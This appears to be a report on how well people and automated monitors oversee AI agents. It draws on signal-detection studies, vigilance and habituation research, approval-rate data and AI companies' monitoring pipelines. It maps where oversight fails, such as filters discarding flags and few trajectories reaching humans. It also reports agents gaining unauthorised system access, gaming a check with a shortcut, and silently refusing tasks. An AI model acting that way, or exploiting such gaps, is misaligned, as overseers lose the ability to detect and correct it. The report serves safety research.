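
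Some amounts of evidence are more likely to come from a target than from a non-target. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

exp(−(x − d′/2)²/2) ÷ exp(−(x + d′/2)²/2) = exp(d′x)

If a share p of cases contain a target, the odds of a target before looking are p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, so after looking they are exp(d′x) × p/(1 − p). When misses and false alarms are equally costly, the observer should report a target whenever these odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

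x* = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

The observer misses every target whose evidence falls below x*. The share of targets missed is Φ(x* − d′/2), where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. The table uses a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5 throughout.

| Share of cases with a target | Best criterion | Targets missed | Non-targets causing a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 11% | 11% |
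| 10% | 0.88 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1.84 | 72% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 93% | 0.003% |

An observer can miss 72% of targets without being negligent, because a strict criterion can produce fewer total errors when targets are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases contain a target. With the strict criterion, the observer misses 72 targets and raises about 10 false alarms, for about 82 errors in all. With the neutral criterion, they would miss only 11 targets but raise about 1,045 false alarms.

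Counting errors this way treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary follow-up. If a miss costs C(miss) and a false alarm costs C(false alarm), the best criterion becomes

x* = [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln(C(miss)/C(false alarm))] / d′

At a prevalence of 1%, (1 − p)/p is 99. If a miss is also 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the two logarithms cancel and the best criterion returns to the neutral point. In the example of 10,000 cases, the neutral criterion would then cause about 2,100 units of harm and the strict one about 7,200, where one unit is the harm from one false alarm.

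An observer who misses most rare targets may be acting rationally but misjudging how much harm each kind of error does. A reviewer's colleagues may complain about a false alarm the same day, whereas a missed deletion may not be discovered for months, if ever, so false alarms can seem like the worse mistake.

The formula is a better guide to the direction of the shift than to its size. The radiologists' criterion was only about 0.4 higher in normal work than in the session, based on the rates that Evans and colleagues measured. With a sensitivity of 1.8 and unchanged costs, the formula gives a rise of about 2.6. The calculation also assumes that the evidence varies as much for targets as for non-targets, which may not be true of luggage or agents' actions.

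*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets than equal rewards did. But when one target was better rewarded and another was more common, prevalence had the stronger influence. Telling reviewers that a miss is very serious may therefore only partly offset their tendency to miss rare problems.

### How people learn that targets are rare

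Observers have to estimate the formula's p from experience. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1–30%) with medium prevalence (40–60%) from 29 publications. At low prevalence, the criterion was higher by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, and sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that some small studies with weaker results went unpublished and that the true average shift is smaller.

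The shift was larger in studies that told people after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms correct "no" answers, which probably teaches people to expect no target. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces where people seldom learn the right answer.

Without feedback, people sometimes shift the other way. Levari and colleagues (2018) had people sort coloured dots, faces and research proposals one at a time. As blue dots, threatening faces or unethical proposals became rarer, people began to count borderline cases they had previously excluded. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. It appears mainly when people classify single items. In searches, withholding feedback has tended to weaken or remove the stricter criterion but has not reliably reversed it.

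Reviewing an agent's work could involve both searching, as when a reviewer scans a long trajectory for a harmful command, and classifying, as when a reviewer decides whether a single command is "risky". A reviewer who is classifying might call milder and milder commands risky as serious ones disappear. Feedback may also mislead reviewers. If they count every accepted run that causes no immediate trouble as a success, they will also count runs with harmful deletions they missed, and will come to believe that such deletions are even rarer than they are. Researchers have tried to counter such expectations with balanced feedback and majority voting among labellers.

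### Were the misses only slips?

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff offered a much less worrying explanation. Someone who has pressed "no" a hundred times in a row may see a target and press "no" anyway, out of habit. To test this, they had 20 young adults search for a tool among other objects in 1,400 displays. Half of them could reverse an answer by pressing a key during the next display.

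| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections were counted, the group with the key had missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools, much like the group without it. They used the key almost entirely to correct misses. People in the group without the key slowed down just after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many of the misses were errors of action, in which people had seen the tool but answered too quickly.

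The result also shows why a change in the measured criterion is not enough to identify what went wrong. The usual formula, applied to the hit and false alarm rates of the group without the key, gives a sensitivity of about 3.7 at all three prevalences. This would happen if people demanded more evidence as tools became rarer, but a habit of pressing "no" produces the same numbers.

The claim that corrections removed the effect is weaker than it looks, because misses in the correction group still rose from 4% to 10%. That increase could be chance, but the group had only ten people, who each saw 20 tools in the rarest condition, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest effect.

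Later experiments showed that the explanation depends on how hard the search is. Rich and colleagues (2008) compared an easy search, in which the target stood out at once, with a harder one in which people had to examine the items. Making people wait before answering removed the prevalence effect in the easy search but not in the hard one, where people seemed to be stopping too soon. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) let people correct their answers in more demanding searches, including searches of simulated luggage, and people still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion therefore does not apply to every search.

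Other attempts to slow people down have also had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts of common targets with feedback helped people detect more of the rare ones, and these bursts also increased false alarms.

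Slips probably don't explain the cancers missed in the hospital. Fleck and Mitroff noted that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, while their participants answered in under three seconds. They thought airport screening, which takes three to five seconds a bag, was closer to their experiment. Habit also doesn't easily explain the misses in the phone game, where about half the bags contained a target.

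Both accounts could apply to AI agents, depending on how people review them. A programmer who clicks "approve" on one command after another may recognise a dangerous one just as they click. A few seconds' delay before the command runs, with a cancel button, would let them correct the slip. The delay would not help a reviewer who skimmed a long trajectory and never saw the dangerous command.

### When serious failures are far rarer than any tested target

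If the prevalence effect carries over to the review of AI agents, reviewers will do worse in practice than in studies where problems are common. Programmers who encountered a silent defect in one task in a thousand, instead of one in three, might well fix a smaller share than Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did. Reviewers may also miss a rare, serious kind of failure while regularly finding common, minor ones, just as players of the phone game missed rare banned items while regularly finding common ones.

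These predictions extrapolate from experiments that used images and mostly went no lower than about 1% prevalence, though the phone game went somewhat lower. Serious harm from an agent might occur in one trajectory in 10,000, or one in a million. At one in 10,000, with a sensitivity of 2.5 and equal weight on misses and false alarms, the best observer under the formula would miss more than 99% of targets. That figure is not a reliable forecast, because the radiologists shifted their criterion much less than the formula prescribes. Reviewers who get little feedback might shift even less.

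If reviewers used a neutral criterion with the same sensitivity, they would catch 89% of the harmful trajectories but also raise false alarms on 11% of the harmless ones. In a set of 10,000 trajectories with one harmful case, they would raise more than 1,000 false alarms. To catch 90% of harmful trajectories with false alarms on only 0.1% of the rest, they would need a sensitivity of about 4.4. They are unlikely to reach that by trying harder, although clearer displays or better information about what each file is for might bring them closer.

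A monitor can raise the prevalence of harmful trajectories among those that reviewers read. If it flags 10 of 10,000 trajectories and the only harmful one is among them, a tenth of what reviewers read is harmful, which is well within the range that researchers have tested. But computer aids of this kind have their own difficulties when targets are rare, and reviewers would never see a harmful trajectory that the monitor failed to flag.

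## How scrutiny changes with time and repetition

How many harmful actions a reviewer catches depends partly on how long they have been watching and how many similar cases they have already approved. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection as a person watches for infrequent signals during a single session. Habituation is the decline in scrutiny after many similar, mostly harmless cases, and it can build up over weeks or months. A programmer who overlooks the deleted tax file at the end of a two-hour session may be showing a vigilance decrement. If they overlook it first thing on Monday, after approving hundreds of harmless runs since the spring, they have more likely become habituated, and rest would do little to change what they expect.

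### Mackworth's clock

The idea of a vigilance decrement comes from wartime radar work. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues cite a 1944 report that operators' performance dropped after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. The report was brief and did not give the number of operators.

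The psychologist Norman Mackworth then reproduced the problem in a laboratory. He had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours. The hand normally moved one position at a time, and the observers had to report the occasional jump of two. Their performance dropped after the first 30 minutes, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to half an hour.

The task required almost no skill, because observers had only one thing to look at and knew what they were waiting for. But a double jump was over in a moment, so anyone whose attention had lapsed could not go back and check. Researchers have since found similar declines in simulations of baggage screening, assembly-line inspection, driving and the reading of medical images. Regulators have responded, for example by limiting how long airport staff may view baggage X-rays without a break.

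### Too much effort or too little to do

Psychologists disagree about why detection falls. Some favor an overload account, in which constant watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Others favor an underload account, in which the task is too monotonous to hold attention and the observer's mind wanders.

The overload account fits the finding that the decline is greatest when events come quickly or when observers must compare each event with a standard held in memory. It also fits a study in which 22 airport baggage screeners looked for simulated threats. Their performance showed little sign of declining over time when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but it did decline when the rate was high. If boredom were the main cause, the busier screeners should have declined less.

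The underload account better explains why the decrement shrinks when the things people look at are more varied, because variety makes a task more interesting without making it easier. Other evidence fits both accounts. Breaks often help, perhaps because they restore depleted resources, as Helton and Wen suggest, or because they interrupt the monotony. Motivated observers' performance also declines less, either because they are less bored or because they are willing to keep making an effort.

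The two accounts suggest different dangers for someone watching an AI agent. Overload would be worst when commands appear faster than the person can judge them, and underload when the agent works for an hour without doing anything notable. Both could occur in the same session.

Hancock has defended the more radical view that the conditions of vigilance experiments create the decrement that researchers set out to measure. To test this, researchers need to study people doing their real jobs.

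### A million women's mammograms

The largest such test took place in England's breast screening programme, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. Both readers usually work through a batch in the same order, so if they tire, they will both be least alert for the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested having one reader start from the other end of the batch, so that each woman's images should reach at least one reader who is still fresh.

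The trial included 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres and 360 readers. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch, typically of about 35 women, to read it in the same order or in opposite orders. Reversing the order made no detectable difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and in 0.87% when they were the same. They also disagreed about equally often in both cases, although pairing a fresh reader with a tired one should have produced more disagreements.

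The trial was large enough for this result to be informative. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was only about one in 2,500. In 30 of the centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same in the 16 centres where they could not.

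Individual readers were also almost equally likely to detect a cancer in the first case of a batch and in the fortieth. But their recall rate, the share of women they wanted to call back for more tests, fell from 6.4% at the first case to 4.6% at the fortieth, and the drop consisted of fewer false alarms.

### Longer sessions and a small possible decline

A batch of 40 cases takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which might be too short for a decrement to develop fully. In a later analysis of the same trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore followed readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. For most readers this meant over two hours of work. The researchers also counted cancers found within three years of screening to estimate how many the readers had missed.

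The researchers again found no significant fall in detection. By the 200th case, readers were recalling about 30% fewer women than at the start and spending 55 seconds on each case instead of 74. Readers chose when to take breaks, so the longest sessions might have been mostly those of quick, confident readers. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length.

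In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, the rate at which radiologists detected cancer fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while their false alarms fell by 19%. The study did not include missed cancers, and the radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the English results are compatible with a decline in detection as small as the one the Norwegian study found. In the English data, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five additional cases (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 4% in the odds, with a range from an 11% fall to a 2% rise, which rules out a large decline.

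Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that as readers spend longer on the task, they require stronger evidence to recall a woman and search more briefly, but remain just as able to distinguish cancer from its absence. Rarity of targets has the same effects in Wolfe and Van Wert's model. In English screening, this shift may lead readers to miss few additional cancers, because they start out recalling women with only minimal signs of cancer, and most of the women they stop recalling are healthy. The same shift could cause more misses among reviewers who require strong evidence from the start.

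### Why the clinic may differ from the laboratory

Mammograms stay on the screen until the reader has finished, so a reader whose mind wanders for ten seconds can look again. An observer of Mackworth's clock would have missed any jump in that time. Mammogram readers also set their own pace and can usually choose when to rest. In the baggage study, screeners who could decide when to stop reported being more engaged.

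Motivation may matter as well. Radiologists know that missing a cancer can kill a patient, while volunteers harm nobody by missing a jump of the clock hand. Mammograms also vary more than clock hands do, and experienced readers may take in much of an image at a glance, so they may miss little when they search for less time. The English studies did not vary these conditions separately, so they cannot show which of them protected the readers.

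Reviewing a finished trajectory resembles reading mammograms in the most important of these respects, because the reviewer can go back over the text. Reviewing may be harder to sustain than reading mammograms, though, since a trajectory can take much longer than a minute to read and demands more memory. Watching an agent while it works is closer to Mackworth's test, because the agent sets the pace and may have deleted a file before the watcher's attention returns.

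### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had one employee in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

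The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second after recognising a danger, to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take control.

A television programme was streaming to the operator's phone throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the journey looking towards where she had put the phone. She glanced down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

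The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, less than the half hour after which the performance of Mackworth's observers declined. But the operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. The investigators described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. Such complacency is closer to habituation than to a vigilance decrement. It also implies that people become more likely to miss a system's failures as the system improves.

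The crash shows how much the design relied on the operator's attention. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier, and although a camera filmed the operators, supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos. But one crash cannot show that the 73 earlier trips made her less attentive, since someone willing to watch television at work might have done so in the first week.

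### Watching an agent while it works

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable AI agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent. The report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose staff test how well agents perform ordinary research tasks.

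In one task, an agent had to label each moment of a fruit fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, showed how he checked such an analysis. He first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. He then checked whether the leg's speed had been smoothed, since brief spikes would otherwise make the labels flicker, and whether a visible cut-off separated the two states. Finally, he checked that the labels covered only periods when the fly was walking, because leg movements mean something else when it is grooming.

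Even these checks can miss a serious error. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0, and others number it 1. If an agent moves data from one kind to the other without correcting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible, but the labels no longer match what the fly was doing.

Another agent had to average the walking speeds of a group of flies. It used a single fly to represent them all, and its answer happened to be close enough to the true average to pass the automatic check. The staff discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps afterward. To catch it live, someone watching would have needed to know that the laboratory first calculates an average for each fly, and to notice that the agent had skipped that step while it was already moving on to the next.

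The amount of material is another obstacle. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that, given a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Somebody following the exchange live would have had to take it in at the agents' pace while deciding whether to step in.

The laboratory's staff ran the tasks and examined the records afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously. The fieldwork is therefore good evidence of how much expertise it takes to recognise a fault. The researchers argue that live monitoring is even harder, but they did not test this. They recommend showing watchers a few cues that matter to the task, such as Ryo's alternating legs, instead of everything the agent does.

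### Four hundred reviewers of agents' code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on habituation to agents. The researchers studied public software projects in which AI agents submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A human reviewer can approve a request, ask for changes or simply comment. The researchers analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, written by the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent-written requests. They sorted the reviews into ten equal groups by the reviewer's experience at the time.

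| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Some of the rise could reflect who was reviewing, if the busiest reviewers supplied most of the reviews in the last group. A safer comparison is between each person's earlier and later reviews, which shows the approval rate rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

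Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written requests from the same projects, and found that the approval rate for these fell while the rate for the agents' requests rose. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' requests and 37.8% of those written by people. In June, they approved 29.1% of the human-written requests, about ten points less than the agents' share. The gap was even wider in July, but that month's figures include only 207 reviews of human-written code.

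The typical size of the agents' requests hardly changed, so shorter changes do not explain why reviewers approved more. The median time between the opening of a request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it does not show that reviewers were reading more carefully.

### Habituation or justified trust

The study did not measure the quality of the code, so the rise in approvals is ambiguous. If a reviewer approves 30 of their first 100 requests and 37 of the next 100, the extra seven may be faulty changes that the reviewer would once have caught, or sound changes from an agent that has improved. The companies behind the agents did update them during 2025.

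Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified trust as the explanation for rising approvals, mainly because of how reviewers' comments changed. They reason that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more requests but keep inspecting them just as closely. The more a reviewer's approvals rose, however, the more their comments tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.56.

Comments are a poor measure of inspection, which weakens this argument. People comment mostly when they find something to object to. If the code improved, a reviewer who read every line as carefully as before would approve more and comment less, which would produce the same correlation.

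The comparison with human-written code makes a general loosening of standards unlikely, but it cannot show whether reviewers grew used to agents or the agents improved, because either change would raise approvals only for agents' code.

Somewhat better evidence for habituation comes from comparing the effects of reviewers' experience and the date. If approvals rose because the agents' code was improving, they should have risen with the date, regardless of the reviewer's experience. The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 343 reviewers and found that approvals tended to rise with experience, while the date made little difference. But each person's experience grows as time passes, and many of the models were fitted to only a dozen or so reviews, too few to separate the two effects reliably. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, and so received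 better code.

Some habituation is likely, because the changes were large and fit well with what happens to people who monitor other reliable systems. The study cannot show how much of the change habituation explains. A direct test would give reviewers equally faulty code early and late in their experience and compare how many faults they caught each time.

### Approving an agent's commands

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. When the agent proposed a plan, however, users rejected it 39% of the time.

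A 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a fully attentive user would approve 97% of commands if that share were harmless and wanted. The contrast with plans is also weak evidence of carelessness, since people may reject a safe plan that isn't what they had in mind.

Anthropic also tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

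This decline happened within a single session, so it could be a vigilance decrement, but repeated approvals could also have produced habituation within hours. The experiment cannot separate the two, because the number of requests and the time spent working rose together. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic does not say how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so it is also unclear whether they lost the ability to recognise danger or only became readier to approve. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands throughout, as ordinary users do with all requests, their sensitivity (d′) would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2, and by the end they could hardly have told dangerous commands from harmless ones. But if that rate dropped from 3% to 0.5%, their sensitivity would have stayed at about 0.9 and only their criterion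 for rejecting commands would have changed.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

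OpenAI has made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. Users previously had to choose between approving actions frequently and giving the agent full access, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Now a separate agent can decide on approval requests instead.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for beginners, which habituation alone would not explain. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That may be a sensible use of limited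 attention, but it works only if the user notices the problem in time, which the operator in Tempe failed to do.

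## What never reaches a human reviewer

When people stop approving each command, software has to select which of an agent's actions a person will see. AI companies face this problem on the largest scale because their own staff use agents constantly. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

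At such a company, trajectories drop out at every step on the way to a human reviewer. Suppose the agent that deleted the tax settings had been working there. Software would log its trajectory, and a monitor might read and flag it. More software would then filter and summarise the flagged trajectories, and a member of staff would read a few of those that remained.

### Records that no monitor reads

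A monitor's flag is useless if nothing records it. For about eleven months, Anthropic's filters for biological-weapons content did not work on its contractors' conversations with its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article from The Next Web, reports that one setting had turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The conversations were saved, and Anthropic later had an AI model search them. The model marked 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams, and the company found no evidence of misuse. These were people's chats, but an agent's trajectory could miss review in the same way.

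More often, a record exists but no monitor checks it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes monitors that covered most of the staff's use of agents, but checked only samples of some kinds of use and none of others. The monitors also left out most evaluations, the tests a company runs to learn what a model can do and how it behaves.

Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations run by an outside organisation. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but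 had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. The company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

### From 100,000 flags to 50 readings

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 trajectories a week, according to an Anthropic Institute publication that Pistillo and colleagues cite. People read about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. Anthropic gave the figure of 50 in April, and Pistillo and colleagues cite the same figure from its August risk report.

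Two automated steps account for the difference. The first is a filter, which in April discarded 95% of one monitor's flags, mainly to remove common kinds of false alarm. If it still discards that share, and does so for every monitor, about 5,000 flagged trajectories a week remain, a hundred times more than people read. The second is a summarising tool, which condenses the trajectories in layers, summarising its own summaries, and brings the most worrying actions to researchers' attention. Researchers therefore rely on descriptions written by an AI model when they choose what to open, just as the programmer in the example relied on the agent's two-line summary.

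IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. The monitoring system flagged about 1,000 conversations as moderately severe and passed them to staff for review. Many came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke misbehaviour to test the system. No conversation from real use reached the highest severity. Staff therefore received about 46 conversations a week, close to Anthropic's 50. The similarity may be a coincidence, but either number is about as many as a small team could read carefully.

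Such a team would struggle to handle a sudden surge in flags. Pistillo and colleagues point out that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, a team clearing 50 a week would need about two years to get through them. They accept that staff could work faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

### One trajectory in a million

Anthropic does not publish the total number of trajectories its agents produce, so Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from the flags. The company says its monitors flag one to two trajectories in every thousand. If 100,000 flags are 0.2% of the total, there are 50 million trajectories a week, and if they are 0.1%, there are 100 million. The share that people read is then

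50 ÷ 50 million = 0.0001%, or 50 ÷ 100 million = 0.00005%

which is one trajectory in every one or two million. OpenAI's figures imply a larger share. If "tens of millions" means between 10 million and 100 million, 1,000 escalated conversations are between 0.001% and 0.01% of the total.

These numbers are rough. Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform and come from separate publications that may not count the same things. In April, for example, Anthropic reported that its monitors flagged about 1% of the traffic they checked. At that rate, 100,000 flags a week would imply only 10 million trajectories, and people would read 0.0005% of them, five to ten times the share Apollo estimated. Apollo's estimate also implies that Anthropic's agents produce at least as many trajectories in a week as OpenAI's did in five months. Either use has grown very quickly or the two companies divide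 an agent's work into units of different sizes.

The estimate also counts only the safety reviewers. Programmers read some of what their own agents do, and colleagues may come across a fault months later while working on the same code. Anthropic says its staff usually review the model's work and do not take its claims at face value. People miss a great deal in that kind of reading, as Dissanayake and colleagues' coding tasks showed, but they do see some of the other 99.9999% of agents' work.

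The share of trajectories that people read doesn't determine what share of the harmful ones they catch. If agents produced 40 harmful trajectories a week and the monitors ranked them all at the top, staff could read all 40 while reading only one trajectory in a million.

An automated monitoring process must be extraordinarily good to send human reviewers only one harmless trajectory in a million and still catch 90% of harmful ones. Under the bell-curve model of signal detection, the threshold for sending a trajectory to reviewers would have to be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average for harmless trajectories. To catch 90% of harmful trajectories, the whole process would then need a sensitivity (d′) of about 4.75 + 1.28, or 6. A sensitivity of 4.4 is enough to catch 90% when one harmless trajectory in a thousand may reach reviewers, but it would catch only 36% at the one-in-a-million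 threshold. The bell curve is unreliable so far from its centre, and blatant misbehaviour may stand out much more sharply than the model assumes, so the calculation is mainly a reason to worry about subtle cases.

### How well the later steps work

Anthropic has tested the early steps more thoroughly than the late ones. In April, the monitor it was then using flagged all five trajectories from a red-teaming exercise, and five of seven trajectories from real internal use that contained reckless behaviour or security risks. When researchers then mixed the five red-team trajectories into a day's ordinary traffic, four got through the next stage. With only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic did not repeat the test for its other monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring whether the changes made them miss more.

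The process brought several of the most important dangerous actions to researchers' attention while staff were using Claude Mythos Preview, the model that the April report assessed. But the model also twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster, and although the monitor flagged both incidents, neither reached a researcher. Anthropic would have liked to see these cases too, and thinks they were probably left out because the filtering stage concentrated on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. The deletion of the tax file could easily be left out for the same reason, because it was an honest mistake during a routine repair.

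There is less evidence about the summaries and the people who read them. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which states that the company "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Apollo knows of no published test of the reviewers at either company, and proposes planting known flaws to measure how many get past both monitors and people.

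Little is known about how well people review what monitors flag. Anthropic's monitors also check the artificial tasks on which its models train, and staff decide what to do about the ones they flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms when the tasks really were flawed. It does not say how often this happened, so it could reflect a few difficult cases or a general reluctance to believe the monitor.

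A problem can also continue after it is caught. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At Anthropic, staff use an internal messaging system to report strange behaviour, then decide how much effort to put into investigating it. The company says it has not evaluated how well these investigations work.

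Outsiders have examined parts of both systems. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's automated monitoring before the April report. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. None were as severe as those the company already knew about. In October, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that METR had also found several vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at OpenAI.

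METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) also examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards. Examples withheld from the public version of the report led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the published evidence. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

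### Three days before anyone noticed

In one of the lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August, Claude agents refused parts of a task without the people in charge noticing, according to a news story on Webull, a trading platform. Somebody found the problem three days later while reviewing the work manually.

An unreported refusal can matter even when nothing harmful appears in the trajectory. Suppose agents are assigned to check 100 files for security flaws, decline to open ten, and report no flaws in the rest. Someone who reads "no flaws found" may release all 100 files. A monitor that looks for dangerous actions may find none, so to notice the problem a reviewer has to compare what the agents did with what they were supposed to do. Even if the refusals were reasonable, the operators needed to know about them to decide what to do.

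A three-day wait for human review is not unusual. Anthropic says its reviewers almost always read a trajectory within a week of the agent producing it, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. But these times apply only to trajectories that the software selects for review.

### Monitors with a narrow task

Monitors avoid some of the problems that affect human reviewers. A model that starts afresh with each trajectory does not tire after two hours or grow used to harmless cases over several months. But the people who adjust its filters might grow used to them. After looking at hundreds of false alarms of one kind, they have good reason to make the filter discard that kind, and the filter will then also discard any real problem that resembles it.

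A narrow task seems to affect AI models much as it affects people. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, June 2026) tested whether models leave out a serious danger when asked about something else. The main experiment used 64 written radiology cases, which Shin generated from templates so that the models could not have seen them before. Each case described a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. Four models received each case with three different instructions. The table shows how often they mentioned the dangerous finding.

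| Model | "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" | Report only the nodule | Report all significant findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |

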